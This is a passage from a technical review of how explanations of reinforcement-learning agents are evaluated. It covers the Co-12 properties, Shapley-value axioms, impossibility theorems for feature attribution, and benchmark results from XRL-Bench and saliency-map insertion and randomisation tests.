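### Developers, users and regulators

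Choosing a standard is harder because people want explanations for different purposes. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), which presents an explanation system called LangXRL, names three goals for developers: to spot abnormal behaviour, to find an agent's limitations, and to build appropriate trust between the agent and its end users. The first two require detail and fidelity, and a developer can spend an afternoon studying a chart. For the third, a person working alongside the agent needs to know when to rely on it and when to overrule it, often within seconds. Gyevnar and Towers conclude that an explanation designed for debugging will help a researcher but will not help end users decide how far to trust the agent.

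What counts as an explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) borrows an example from the philosophical literature on causes, in which a man who lives near a waste incinerator has lung trouble. Someone who already knows where he lives needs to hear what the particles from the incinerator do to the lungs, while someone who knows about the particles needs to hear where he lives. In the same way, "the agent expects to eat the ghosts" explains the right turn at the junction to a regular player, but the turn will still seem irrational to a newcomer who does not know that power pills make ghosts edible.

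Regulators are concerned with legal rights and obligations. Krajna and colleagues point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018. As they read it, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automatic processing and, where they have consented to such processing, a right to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. They also cite the EU's AI Act, then a proposal and now law, as a source of new obligations. Someone challenging a decision needs the true reasons for that decision. A short video of the agent's most dramatic moments may be instructive to its developers, but it leaves out almost every individual case. A high average satisfaction score does not help a person who believes the agent got their case wrong.

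These needs conflict because a method that does well on one standard usually does worse on another. Summaries of a policy leave out detail so that people can understand them, and a tree small enough to read usually copies the agent less exactly than a large one. Explanations that users rate highly also may not help them perform better. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to work out an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions, and found that ratings of how easy and how understandable the explanations were did not correlate with correct answers.

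### Attempts at a common standard

One response to all this is to write down every property that a good explanation should have. The best-known list is the Co-12 properties, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2023 for explainable AI in general. Six properties concern the content of an explanation:

- **Correctness:** it is true to the model.
- **Completeness:** it covers enough of what the model does.
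- **Consistency:** the same input gets the same explanation.
- **Continuity:** similar inputs get similar explanations.
- **Contrastivity:** it distinguishes this output from the alternatives.
- **Covariate complexity:** the features it refers to are simple enough to grasp.

Three more concern presentation: compactness, composition (the format and organization), and confidence (whether the explanation comes with a measure of certainty). The last three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already knows), and controllability (whether the user can adjust the explanation or ask for more).

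The Co-12 list is a good reminder of the properties a single score leaves out, but it does not rank them. Two of them, correctness and coherence, conflict whenever an agent behaves oddly. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, object that the list mainly suits feature attributions in supervised learning, where a model maps fixed inputs to labels, and does not apply directly to agents' policies.

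The objection seems to apply more to the tests attached to the properties than to the properties themselves, since a film of clips can still be judged for correctness or compactness. However, none of the twelve properties specifically covers whether an explanation conveys what the agent expects to happen later, which is often the reason for its action.

Veronese and colleagues propose their own measures. They translate an agent's policy into logical rules, then calculate, among other things, how well the rules match the agent's behaviour and how much the rules change during training. These measures suit delayed and changing behaviour better than a test designed for photographs. But they apply only to rules, so researchers cannot use them to choose between a saliency map and a reward chart.

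Dembinsky and colleagues set out to organize the existing metrics for scoring explanations without human participants. They looked for every paper that had proposed a new one, with a last database search in January 2025, and found 362 publications. The database search, aimed mainly at earlier reviews, supplied only six of these. They found 317 by following references, because authors tend to introduce a metric in a paper about a new explanation method, and the field has no common vocabulary to search for.

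They sorted the results into 41 groups of metrics that work in similar ways, and tied each group to one or more of seven aims:

| Aim | What the explanation method should do |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | Keep the explanation short |
| Plausibility | Match what people expect |
| Coverage | Provide an explanation for every case |
| Fidelity | Reflect the model's true reasoning |
| Continuity | Explain similar cases similarly |
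| Consistency | Give the same result when repeated |
| Efficiency | Run quickly and work widely |

Fidelity is the property measured most often. Eighteen of the 41 groups of metrics measure it directly and three more do so in part, while only one measures efficiency. Having so many ways to measure fidelity is a sign of disagreement about it, and Dembinsky and colleagues say that no approach to quantifying it is generally accepted. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score. The review did not test the metrics against each other, so it gives no basis for choosing among the 18 groups when their results disagree. Dembinsky and colleagues advise putting fidelity first when in doubt, using several complementary metrics, and comparing the scores with those of a random explanation.

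The review also leaves a gap for agents. It recognizes five types of explanation: feature attributions, concepts, examples, readable surrogate models and natural language. Saliency maps, Shapley values and VIPER fit easily, and clips of past play can count as examples. Reward decomposition and reward forecasts, which draw least on work on classifiers, have no obvious place because they break down the reward an agent expects rather than what it sees.

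In *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pocius, Neal and Fern proposed three shared tasks, rather than shared metrics, for evaluating explanations. They built the tasks in StarCraft II, a strategy game. Strategy games contain more decisions with reasons worth explaining than Atari games, which consist largely of split-second control. Saulières cites the tasks as one of the few efforts that can compare explanations of different types, whereas XRL-Bench, a later benchmark, covers only feature attributions. Milani and colleagues recommend having both kinds of benchmark, with people taking part in each. When they wrote, they knew of only one benchmark with a principled way to involve people, and it concerned learning from human feedback, not explanation.

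Researchers have not adopted any of these proposals as a common standard. Seven years after the StarCraft II tasks appeared, Saulières still lists a unified way of comparing methods among the field's needs, and Veronese and colleagues, in the same year, find that the field still lacks shared metrics. Other work also uses StarCraft II, including the user study of LangXRL, which paired a skirmish from the game with a driving task, but studies that use the same game may still use different tests. Fernandes and Sardinha, in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, observe that research on explanations for human-agent teams has relied on hand-written policies in custom environments. Even Gyevnar and Towers, who call for standardized benchmarks, illustrate their tests in a new grid world they designed, with farmers, soldiers and skeletons.

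The most widely adopted proposal is Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification of tests. Authors use it to label the test they have run, but it does not restrict which test they choose.

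## Theoretical results on whether one method can be best

If researchers cannot agree on a test, they might instead be able to prove that one method is best. They would list what a good explanation must do and show that only one method does it. Theorists have come closest to this in feature attribution. Only one formula satisfies the conditions behind the Shapley value, but other theorems limit what anyone can infer from attribution scores.

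### The Shapley axioms

The argument for the Shapley value relies on four axioms, which Beechey and colleagues restate for agents. In the first axiom, $v(F)$ is the result when every feature is known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the result when none is known, and $\phi_i$ is the credit given to feature $i$.

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole change, so $\sum_i \phi_i = v(F) - v(\varnothing)$.
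- Linearity: if a result is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's credit is the same weighted sum of its two credits.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every combination receive the same credit.
- Nullity: a feature that makes no difference to any combination receives no credit.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula satisfies all four. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties have a majority and no party has one alone, so the formula gives each party one third of the credit.

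Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although they also remark that it does. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, yet it gives credit to a feature that has no effect. Nullity is therefore needed to guarantee that an irrelevant feature scores zero.

The axioms determine how to divide a total, but not which total to divide. Every choice of $v$ has its own Shapley values, and all of them are equally fair by these axioms.

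### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Earlier work on agents had mostly overlooked that choice. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, researchers had applied SHAP, a Python package built for supervised models, to an agent's policy or value function. SHAP treats features as independent, so it can evaluate the agent on impossible states. Some researchers also applied it to policies that output a single discrete action, which requires averaging the actions' numbers, so that if left is 1, up is 2 and right is 3, the average of left and right is up.

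The main objection concerns the value function. In a small grid world, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and going up is always best. The return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. Someone who doesn't know the agent's row would predict 8.5. Learning that it is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate receives a credit of −0.5. But the agent goes up whatever it knows about its position, so its return from the lower row is 8 whether or not it knows its row, and this knowledge contributes nothing to its performance.

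The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is zero everywhere and every square receives zero credit, even the two opposing marks that force the agent to block. When Beechey and colleagues instead measured how much worse the agent's results would be without each piece of information, those two marks scored highest.

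The example of the car that follows road signs illustrates all three kinds of explanation. The reward is −1 for each move and 10 for arriving, and a wrong turn at the second junction ends the trip. Direction and distance receive equal credit throughout, because either one is enough to identify the turn. The table lists the credit for each.

| What the credits explain | First junction | Second junction |
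|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: the return the car collects | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: an estimate of the return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The outcome credit at the first junction is zero because both routes are equally long. At the second, a car that read neither feature would turn at random and average 4, while a car that read either one would collect 9. The two features share the difference of 5. The predictions start from 8.5, the average of the returns from the two junctions, and move to 8 or 9.

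All of these numbers satisfy the axioms, so the axioms cannot determine which row a spectator needs. The rows can also rank features differently. In another grid world, the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of the best action more than the vertical one does, yet both contribute equally to performance. Knowing the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst action more likely.

A developer also cannot average the scores to find out which features matter overall. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's behaviour credit averages exactly zero over the states the agent visits. Each credit measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour, and the departures cancel out. Credits for outcomes need not cancel, but it is unclear what their average would mean.

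Even a correct score is easy to misread. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the credits for a taxi's two coordinates and gave a plausible reason for the swapped values. They corrected the error in the longer version, where they warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning.

### The choice of reference value

Credit also depends on the reference state that the current state is compared with. Suppose an agent's output is $f = 2a + b$ and the current state is $a = 1$, $b = 3$. For a weighted sum with a single reference state, a feature's Shapley credit is its weight times the difference between its current and reference values. With the reference $(0, 0)$, $a$ receives $2 \times 1 = 2$ and $b$ receives $3$. With the reference $(0, 2)$, $a$ still receives $2$ but $b$ receives only $3 - 2 = 1$. The most important feature changes from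 $b$ to $a$, although the agent and the current state are the same.

Both answers satisfy all four axioms. If $b$ is the number of ghosts nearby, a reference of 0 compares the scene with an empty maze, and a reference of 2 might compare it with a typical moment. SVERL uses the states the agent visits as its reference. If further training led the agent into parts of the maze with fewer ghosts, the credit for three nearby ghosts could rise even if the agent responded to them as before.

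Saliency maps involve the same choice, because a solid patch and a blur compare the frame with different alternatives. A disagreement between two maps therefore doesn't show that either method has failed.

### A no-free-lunch theorem

Much of this disagreement has a common source. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME, occlusion, plain gradients and a common way of computing SHAP, all do the same kind of thing. Each fits a simple model $g$ to the complicated model $f$ around the current input $x_0$:

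$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models, usually weighted sums. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of disturbances $\xi$ that the method applies to the input, and $\ell$ measures the error of $g$ on each disturbed input. The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhoods and error measures. For example, occlusion removes one feature at a time, while gradients use infinitesimal changes.

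The theorem concerns the case where no simple model matches $f$ everywhere. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove that an explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, has a worst-case error of at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood.

Approximating a curve with a straight line shows why. Suppose the function $f(x) = x^2$, for $x$ between 0 and 2, is explained at $x_0 = 0$ by the flat line $g = 0$. The line is almost perfect close to 0 but wrong by 4 at $x = 2$. The best single line for the whole range, $2x - 0.5$, is never wrong by more than 0.5, so $d = 0.5$. The proof uses a neighbourhood that stretches from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation does worst, here $x = 2$. The explanation's error at that input must be at least $d$, because no line has a worst error smaller than $d$.

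The theorem sets a minimum for the worst error of every explanation, but despite its name, it does not show that all explanations are equally good. The line $g = -1$ is further from the curve than $g = 0$ at every point, and the theorem allows one method to be worse than another in the same way. The neighbourhood where an explanation does badly may also be irrelevant, since in a game it could include a screen that no sequence of moves produces.

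Han and colleagues also conclude that once someone specifies the neighbourhood and the error measure, the best explanation is the one that minimizes that error. They recommend methods that can recover $f$ exactly when $f$ is itself simple. For $f = 2a + b$ with continuous features, this favours gradients, which return the weights 2 and 1. Occlusion with a reference of zero returns 2 and 3 at $a = 1$, $b = 3$. For features with several distinct values, such as the squares of a game board, they find none of the eight methods suitable.

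But if a user wants to know how much of the total of 5 came from each feature, the better answer is 2 and 3. The recommendation assumes that explanations are for predicting how the output changes.

### Impossibility theorems for attribution

That purpose is common. For example, a developer who sees a high score for a ghost's distance may conclude that the agent would act differently if the ghost moved a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether such conclusions are safe. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data, which is the efficiency axiom again. A method is linear, in their sense, if a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the output is a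 sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the current input.

The theorems require two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and some of the reference data lie outside the small range of interest. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

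Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any local behaviour is compatible with any score. The proof keeps the function unchanged near the present input and changes it further away. Suppose that the Q-value of going right depends only on the distance to a ghost, and is 12 at the present distance of three steps and 10 at the reference distance of ten steps. Completeness then requires a score of $12 - 10 = 2$, whether the Q-value rises or falls as the ghost comes slightly closer.

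They express the consequence as a limit on any test based on the score. Let the specificity be the test's worst-case probability of accepting "rising" for models that do rise, and let the sensitivity be its worst-case probability of rejecting "rising" for models that fall. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

and a coin toss already achieves a total of 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that explanation methods can also fail on functions other than the worst case, including those that training produces. For a family of very simple curves, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained networks on five tabular data sets and three image collections. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was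 close to chance on images. These networks were supervised models, so the results make similar failures plausible for agents but don't show how common they are.

The gradient is provably better than some other attribution methods at detecting whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can do this perfectly, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing.

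For larger changes, they propose querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one varies it at random $n$ times and checks whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature and the feature varies within a distance $\delta$, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least

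$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 22 queries are enough for a 90% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. In one of the paper's examples, varying ten features together takes about 20,000 queries.

The theorems do not apply to the usual version of SVERL, which is not linear in the required sense because it can credit a feature that the policy never uses. Its scores still may not reliably predict what happens when a ghost moves.

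### Simple models and other kinds of explanation

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) requires an explanation of a single decision to help someone who already knows the model's output rule out some of the model's possible behaviour on other inputs. This is a low bar, but gradients and counterfactual explanations fail to meet it if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP fails if the model could be any decision tree. The same methods pass when there is a limit on how sharply the function can change or how deep the tree can grow. The proofs cover only tabular data.

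This suggests that SHAP scores would be informative about a small tree extracted with VIPER, but a person could read that tree without them.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, although scores for whole groups can. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an explanation can rule out some behaviour without representing the function fully. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which also concerns correlated features, proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rely on different features. If the features' order of importance is reversed between two such models, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them.

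Other types of explanation also have limits. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that some of its reasonable-looking axioms are incompatible, so no counterfactual method can satisfy them all. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that an explanation of a system's entire behaviour cannot be both interpretable and completely faithful if the environment is complex and the system performs well. So a decision tree small enough to read cannot reproduce everything a strong agent does in a sufficiently complex game.

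None of these theorems ranks saliency maps against policy summaries or decision trees. Han and colleagues' proof makes no assumption about the form of the simple model, so it could apply to a tree that imitates an agent. But it requires a definite prediction for every input, and a film of clips provides none until a viewer guesses what the agent will do. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems apply only to explanations that give each feature a number, which neither a film nor a chart of rewards does, so their failure results for SHAP are not evidence in favour of HIGHLIGHTS.

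### Several criteria and no agreed weights

A comparison across types needs criteria that apply to all of them, such as fidelity or how well people can predict the agent's behavior. With more than one criterion, there may be no single best method. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) uses the standard definition of dominance, in which one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. There is no neutral way to choose among them without agreed weights for the criteria.

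Suppose three explanations of the same Ms. Pac-Man agent receive these invented scores out of ten.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Users' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bars | 9 | 5 |
| Decision tree | 6 | 8 |
| Film of clips | 5 | 7 |

The tree dominates the film, so the film is never the best choice on these two criteria alone. The choice between the bars and the tree depends on the weights. If fidelity has weight $w$ and prediction has weight $1 - w$, the bars score $5 + 4w$ and the tree scores $8 - 2w$, so the bars score higher when $w$ is more than one half. The tree would no longer dominate the film if we added a third criterion, such as working without readable features, because HIGHLIGHTS can use an agent that plays from pixels.

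One method rarely beats another on every criterion when the list of criteria is long. If a coin toss decided which method was better on each criterion, one method would dominate the other on all seven of Dembinsky and colleagues' aims in 1 pair out of 64, and on all twelve Co-12 properties in 1 pair out of 2,048. Real criteria are not independent, however. Dominance is more common when methods that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, and rarer when criteria conflict, as faithfulness and robustness do in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024).

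Dominance can still rule out bad options. In an image experiment in the same paper, the existing methods used for comparison were not on the Pareto front, so better explanations could be found without agreeing on how to weight the criteria. But being on the front does not make an explanation good. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a saliency map highlighting the entire image is complete, since it leaves out nothing relevant. No other map can beat it on completeness, even though it is useless as an explanation.

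The best reply to the argument from several criteria is that people rarely need one explanation to serve every purpose. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability, argues that no one can meaningfully judge an explanation without stating its purpose and the properties it needs. An auditor may put robustness first, while a developer debugging interactively may put speed first. The purpose determines how to weight the criteria, or sets a minimum standard that some methods fail. For example, the developer may want to know whether moving a ghost one step would change the agent's turn. Running the agent on the altered state answers this directly, unlike a Shapley value.

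Fixing the purpose and audience can therefore make it possible to rank the methods again, but only for that use. A proof can establish the ranking only if success is defined mathematically. If success means that new players predict the agent's next move, researchers have to test the explanations on new players.

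## Computational tests of explanations

Testing explanations on players takes time and money, and players cannot tell whether an explanation accurately describes the network. Researchers therefore also use programs to score explanations. In most of these tests, the program derives a prediction from the explanation and checks it against the agent. For example, if an attribution gives a ghost's distance a high score, hiding that distance should change what the agent does.

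### Masking, noise and stability

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, use five measures for feature attributions. Two of them hide features by setting them to zero. Let $x_i^{\text{top }K}$ be the state $x_i$ with its $K$ highest-scoring features set to zero. The accuracy on important features masked (AIM) is the share of states in which the agent still picks its original action:

$$\text{AIM}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi(x_i^{\text{top }K}) = \pi(x_i)\bigr].$$

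A good attribution has a low AIM, because an agent that has lost the information it relies on should often choose differently. AUM is the same calculation with the $K$ lowest-scoring features set to zero, and a good attribution has a high AUM. (*XRL-Bench* describes AUM as a measure of disparity, but high values count as good in its tables, which makes sense only if AUM measures agreement.) Both results depend on $K$, so Xiong and colleagues calculate them for every $K$ and take the area under the curve, which is effectively an average.

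Two more measures disturb the features slightly. If $f(x)$ is the agent's output for the action under explanation, the prediction gap on important features (PGI) is

$$\text{PGI}_K(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x) - f(x')\bigr|,$$

where $x'$ is the state after the program has added a little random noise to the $K$ highest-scoring features. PGU does the same to the lowest-scoring ones. A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU.

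Masking and noise can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature. For example, suppose a spacecraft fires its engine whenever its height is below 10, and it is now at 30. A little noise never moves the height below 10, so the prediction gap is zero, but masking the height by setting it to zero makes the craft fire. Conversely, if a feature raises every Q-value by the same amount, adding noise to it produces a large gap, but masking it doesn't change the chosen action.

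The fifth measure, relative input stability (RIS), compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input. If $e_x$ is the list of scores for state $x$, then

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\bigl\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \bigr\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert (x-x')/x \rVert,\ \epsilon\bigr)},$$

where $x'$ runs over states close to $x$, the divisions are feature by feature, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Low values are good. Suppose a state has two features, 10 and 4, with scores of 0.5 and 0.01. Raising the first feature to 10.1 changes it by 1%. If its score rises to 0.51 and the other score stays put, the explanation has changed by 2% and the ratio is 2. If the second score also moves, from 0.01 to 0.02, it has changed by 100% and the ratio jumps to about 100, although nobody would notice the difference in a bar chart. Features that barely matter can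 therefore decide the result.

### Seven methods in XRL-Bench

Xiong and colleagues applied these measures to seven attribution methods on four games whose states are lists of numbers: Cart Pole (4 features), Lunar Lander (8), Flappy Bird (12) and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty (520). They also tested five of the methods on the screens of Breakout and Pong. They call the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues "perturbation saliency". DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients use the network's gradients or pass contributions back through its layers. TabularLIME is LIME for lists of numbers.

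The seventh method, TabularSHAP, is the researchers' own. It trains a large collection of decision trees to imitate the agent, then calculates Shapley values for the trees, so strictly speaking its scores describe the trees rather than the agent. On the basketball game it takes 0.003 seconds per state, compared with about 10 seconds for GradientSHAP and TabularLIME. The benchmark comes from the games company NetEase, which also uses TabularSHAP on its game bots.

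The table below gives the results for Lunar Lander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Bold marks the best score in each column.

| Method | AIM (low is good) | AUM (high is good) | PGI (high is good) | PGU (low is good) | RIS (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | **0.116** | **0.693** | 5.258 | 4.895 | 2.646 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 | **2.623** |
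| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 | 3.134 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 | 2.800 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | **6.179** | **3.755** | 2.871 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 | 6.408 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 | 4.878 |

Explanation methods rank differently on four tests that are all supposed to measure fidelity, even with the same agent in the same game. TabularSHAP comes first on both masking tests and fifth on both noise tests, while TabularLIME's rankings are the reverse.

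The other games also have no overall winner:

| Game | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | TabularSHAP | TabularSHAP | TabularLIME | TabularLIME | TabularSHAP |
| Cart Pole | TabularSHAP | TabularSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Flappy Bird | TabularSHAP | SARFA | Integrated Gradients | TabularSHAP | DeepSHAP |
| Breakout | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepSHAP | Integrated Gradients |
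| Pong | DeepSHAP | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP | DeepSHAP |

The masking and noise tests conflict most on Cart Pole. TabularSHAP has the best scores there on both masking tests by a wide margin (0.134 and 0.960). Yet noise on the features it ranks as unimportant changes the agent's output more (0.522) than noise on the features it ranks as important (0.452), the opposite of what the noise tests should show if its ranking were right.

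Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on the noise tests to the tests themselves, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theory and often gives imprecise results. But the tests that TabularSHAP wins set features to zero, which is also a perturbation and usually a larger one, so the criticism applies equally to them. Xiong and colleagues give a more useful explanation for TabularLIME, which they say does well on PGI and PGU because it tracks the output for the same action as those metrics do. If that is right, these scores partly measure how closely a method resembles the test.

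Some methods give negative scores to features that count against an action, and it is debatable whether a large negative score makes a feature important. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features both by raw score and by absolute value, and kept whichever result was better. SARFA and perturbation saliency produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and only the other methods could benefit from the choice. They also have the two worst masking scores on Lunar Lander. Keeping the better result is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as those in the table, but it could decide close comparisons, such as the one on the basketball game, where TabularSHAP beats TabularLIME on AIM by 0.214 to 0.215.

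The tables include no random attribution for comparison, but comparing AIM with AUM gives a rough baseline, since a random ranking of the features would on average score the same on both. In Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, six of the seven methods have a higher AIM than AUM, which means that hiding the features they rank as important disturbed the agent less than hiding the rest. TabularSHAP is the only method whose AIM (0.331) is lower than its AUM (0.566), as it should be. SARFA has the highest AUM, 0.573, but its AIM is 0.593.

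On the two image games, the gradient-based methods mostly beat SARFA and perturbation saliency. In Breakout, their PGU lies between 0.347 and 0.384, against 0.621 and 0.991 for the other two. The AUM scores for Pong, however, are weak evidence about any method because they all lie between 0.148 and 0.169, and an agent picking at random among Pong's six actions would match its original choice one time in six, or 0.167. Once enough of the screen is black, the agent seems unable to choose its original action reliably, whichever pixels remain.

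### The insertion curve

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods: Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity, RISE, LIME and SARFA. To test them, they started with a completely covered frame and uncovered the pixels in order of importance. They avoided the more common deletion test, which covers the important pixels first, because it works too much like the methods being tested. The agents were deep Q-networks for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and the test used 1,000 states from each game. The agents played Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

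Each step uncovers 84 of the frame's 7,056 pixels. If $M_k$ marks the pixels visible after step $k$ and $B$ is the covering, the agent sees

$$I_k = I \odot M_k + B \odot (1 - M_k),$$

and the score is the area under the curve of its output, again in effect an average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h(I_k).$$

A map that puts the right pixels first makes the output recover early, which gives a large area.

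A Q-value mixes how good the state is with how good the action is, so Huber and colleagues ran the test with two choices of $h$. To measure the state's value, they divided the Q-value of the agent's original action $a$ by its value on the uncovered frame, $Q(I_k,a)/Q(I,a)$, and to measure the action's value, they used the advantage $A(I_k,a)$. They also covered parts of the frame in two ways, with plain black and with random noise, because Tomsett and colleagues had found in 2020 that such tests on image classifiers are sensitive to the type of perturbation.

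These are some of the scores for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Map | State value, black | State value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
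| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches is the best method in the table for state value when the test also uses black, but it does worse than a random map when the test uses noise. Changing the patches from black to grey reverses both results. SARFA's advantage scores reverse in the same way when blurred circles replace black ones. Each pair of rows uses the same agent, states and basic method.

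Results also vary widely across states. The average of 3.08 for Occlusion Sensitivity has a standard deviation of 3.2, so the ranking in many states differs from the average ranking. For Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat every method in the main comparison when the test used a noise covering and measured the advantage. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns, with the LIME variants ahead on most measures.

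Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of saliency map should depend on whether the user wants to understand the agent's estimate of the state or its preference for an action. Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE were best suited to explaining the state estimate, and SARFA to explaining the action preference. The choice should also depend on which kind of disturbance is meaningful in the application, since each map shows only how sensitive the agent is to the kind used to produce it. Huber and colleagues regard the difference between state estimates and action preferences as a property of the agents, and the dependence on the kind of disturbance as a possible flaw in the methods. RISE came closest to working in every condition, but it did considerably worse than Occlusion Sensitivity or SARFA did when their settings suited the test.

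The maps support the first distinction. The game's score display gives the agent a lot of information about how well things are going but little about which way to turn. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked the display as relevant, while all the other methods regularly did.

This may help to explain why SARFA does well here and badly in XRL-Bench. For an agent with Q-values, a prediction gap includes changes in the state's value, which SARFA is designed to ignore. The basketball agent in XRL-Bench learned its policy directly, and SARFA's PGI for that agent is 0.952, close to the best score of 0.954. But perturbation saliency, which does not single out one action, scores 0.951 on the same game, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

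A method's rank also depends on its settings. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them with the same insertion scores that they later reported. This is fair to every method but shows each at its best on this particular test. They tuned on ten states and accepted only settings that produced a map within three seconds. That limit excluded SARFA's best setting, black circles with a radius of one pixel, which scored 7.03 on the combined tuning measure but took 12 seconds. The best SARFA setting within the limit scored 1.46. Someone who needs only a handful of maps and can wait 12 seconds for each should not rely on a ranking made under that limit.

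### Randomising the network

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. A method that simply traced the outlines of objects would highlight Ms. Pac-Man and the ghosts for any agent, including one that had never been trained. The sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers catches such methods. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and compares each new map with the original. With $S_0$ for the original map and $S_j$ for the map after randomising the last $j$ layers, the result is

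$$\rho_j = \max\bigl(\text{sim}(S_0, S_j),\ \text{sim}(S_0, \bar S_j)\bigr),$$

where $\bar S_j$ is the inverted map, so that two maps differing only in sign still count as similar. High similarity is a bad result.

Huber and colleagues used three measures of the similarity between two maps: the correlation between their pixels' ranks, a standard index of structural similarity between images, and the correlation between their edges. They first adjusted these measures so that pairs of random maps scored close to zero. All but two of the methods then passed.

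Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. To find out why, they altered the method in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when the researchers replaced the formula, which adds up the changes in all the actions' scores, with one that follows only the chosen action. This was the first computational support for Puri and colleagues' criticism of the formula.

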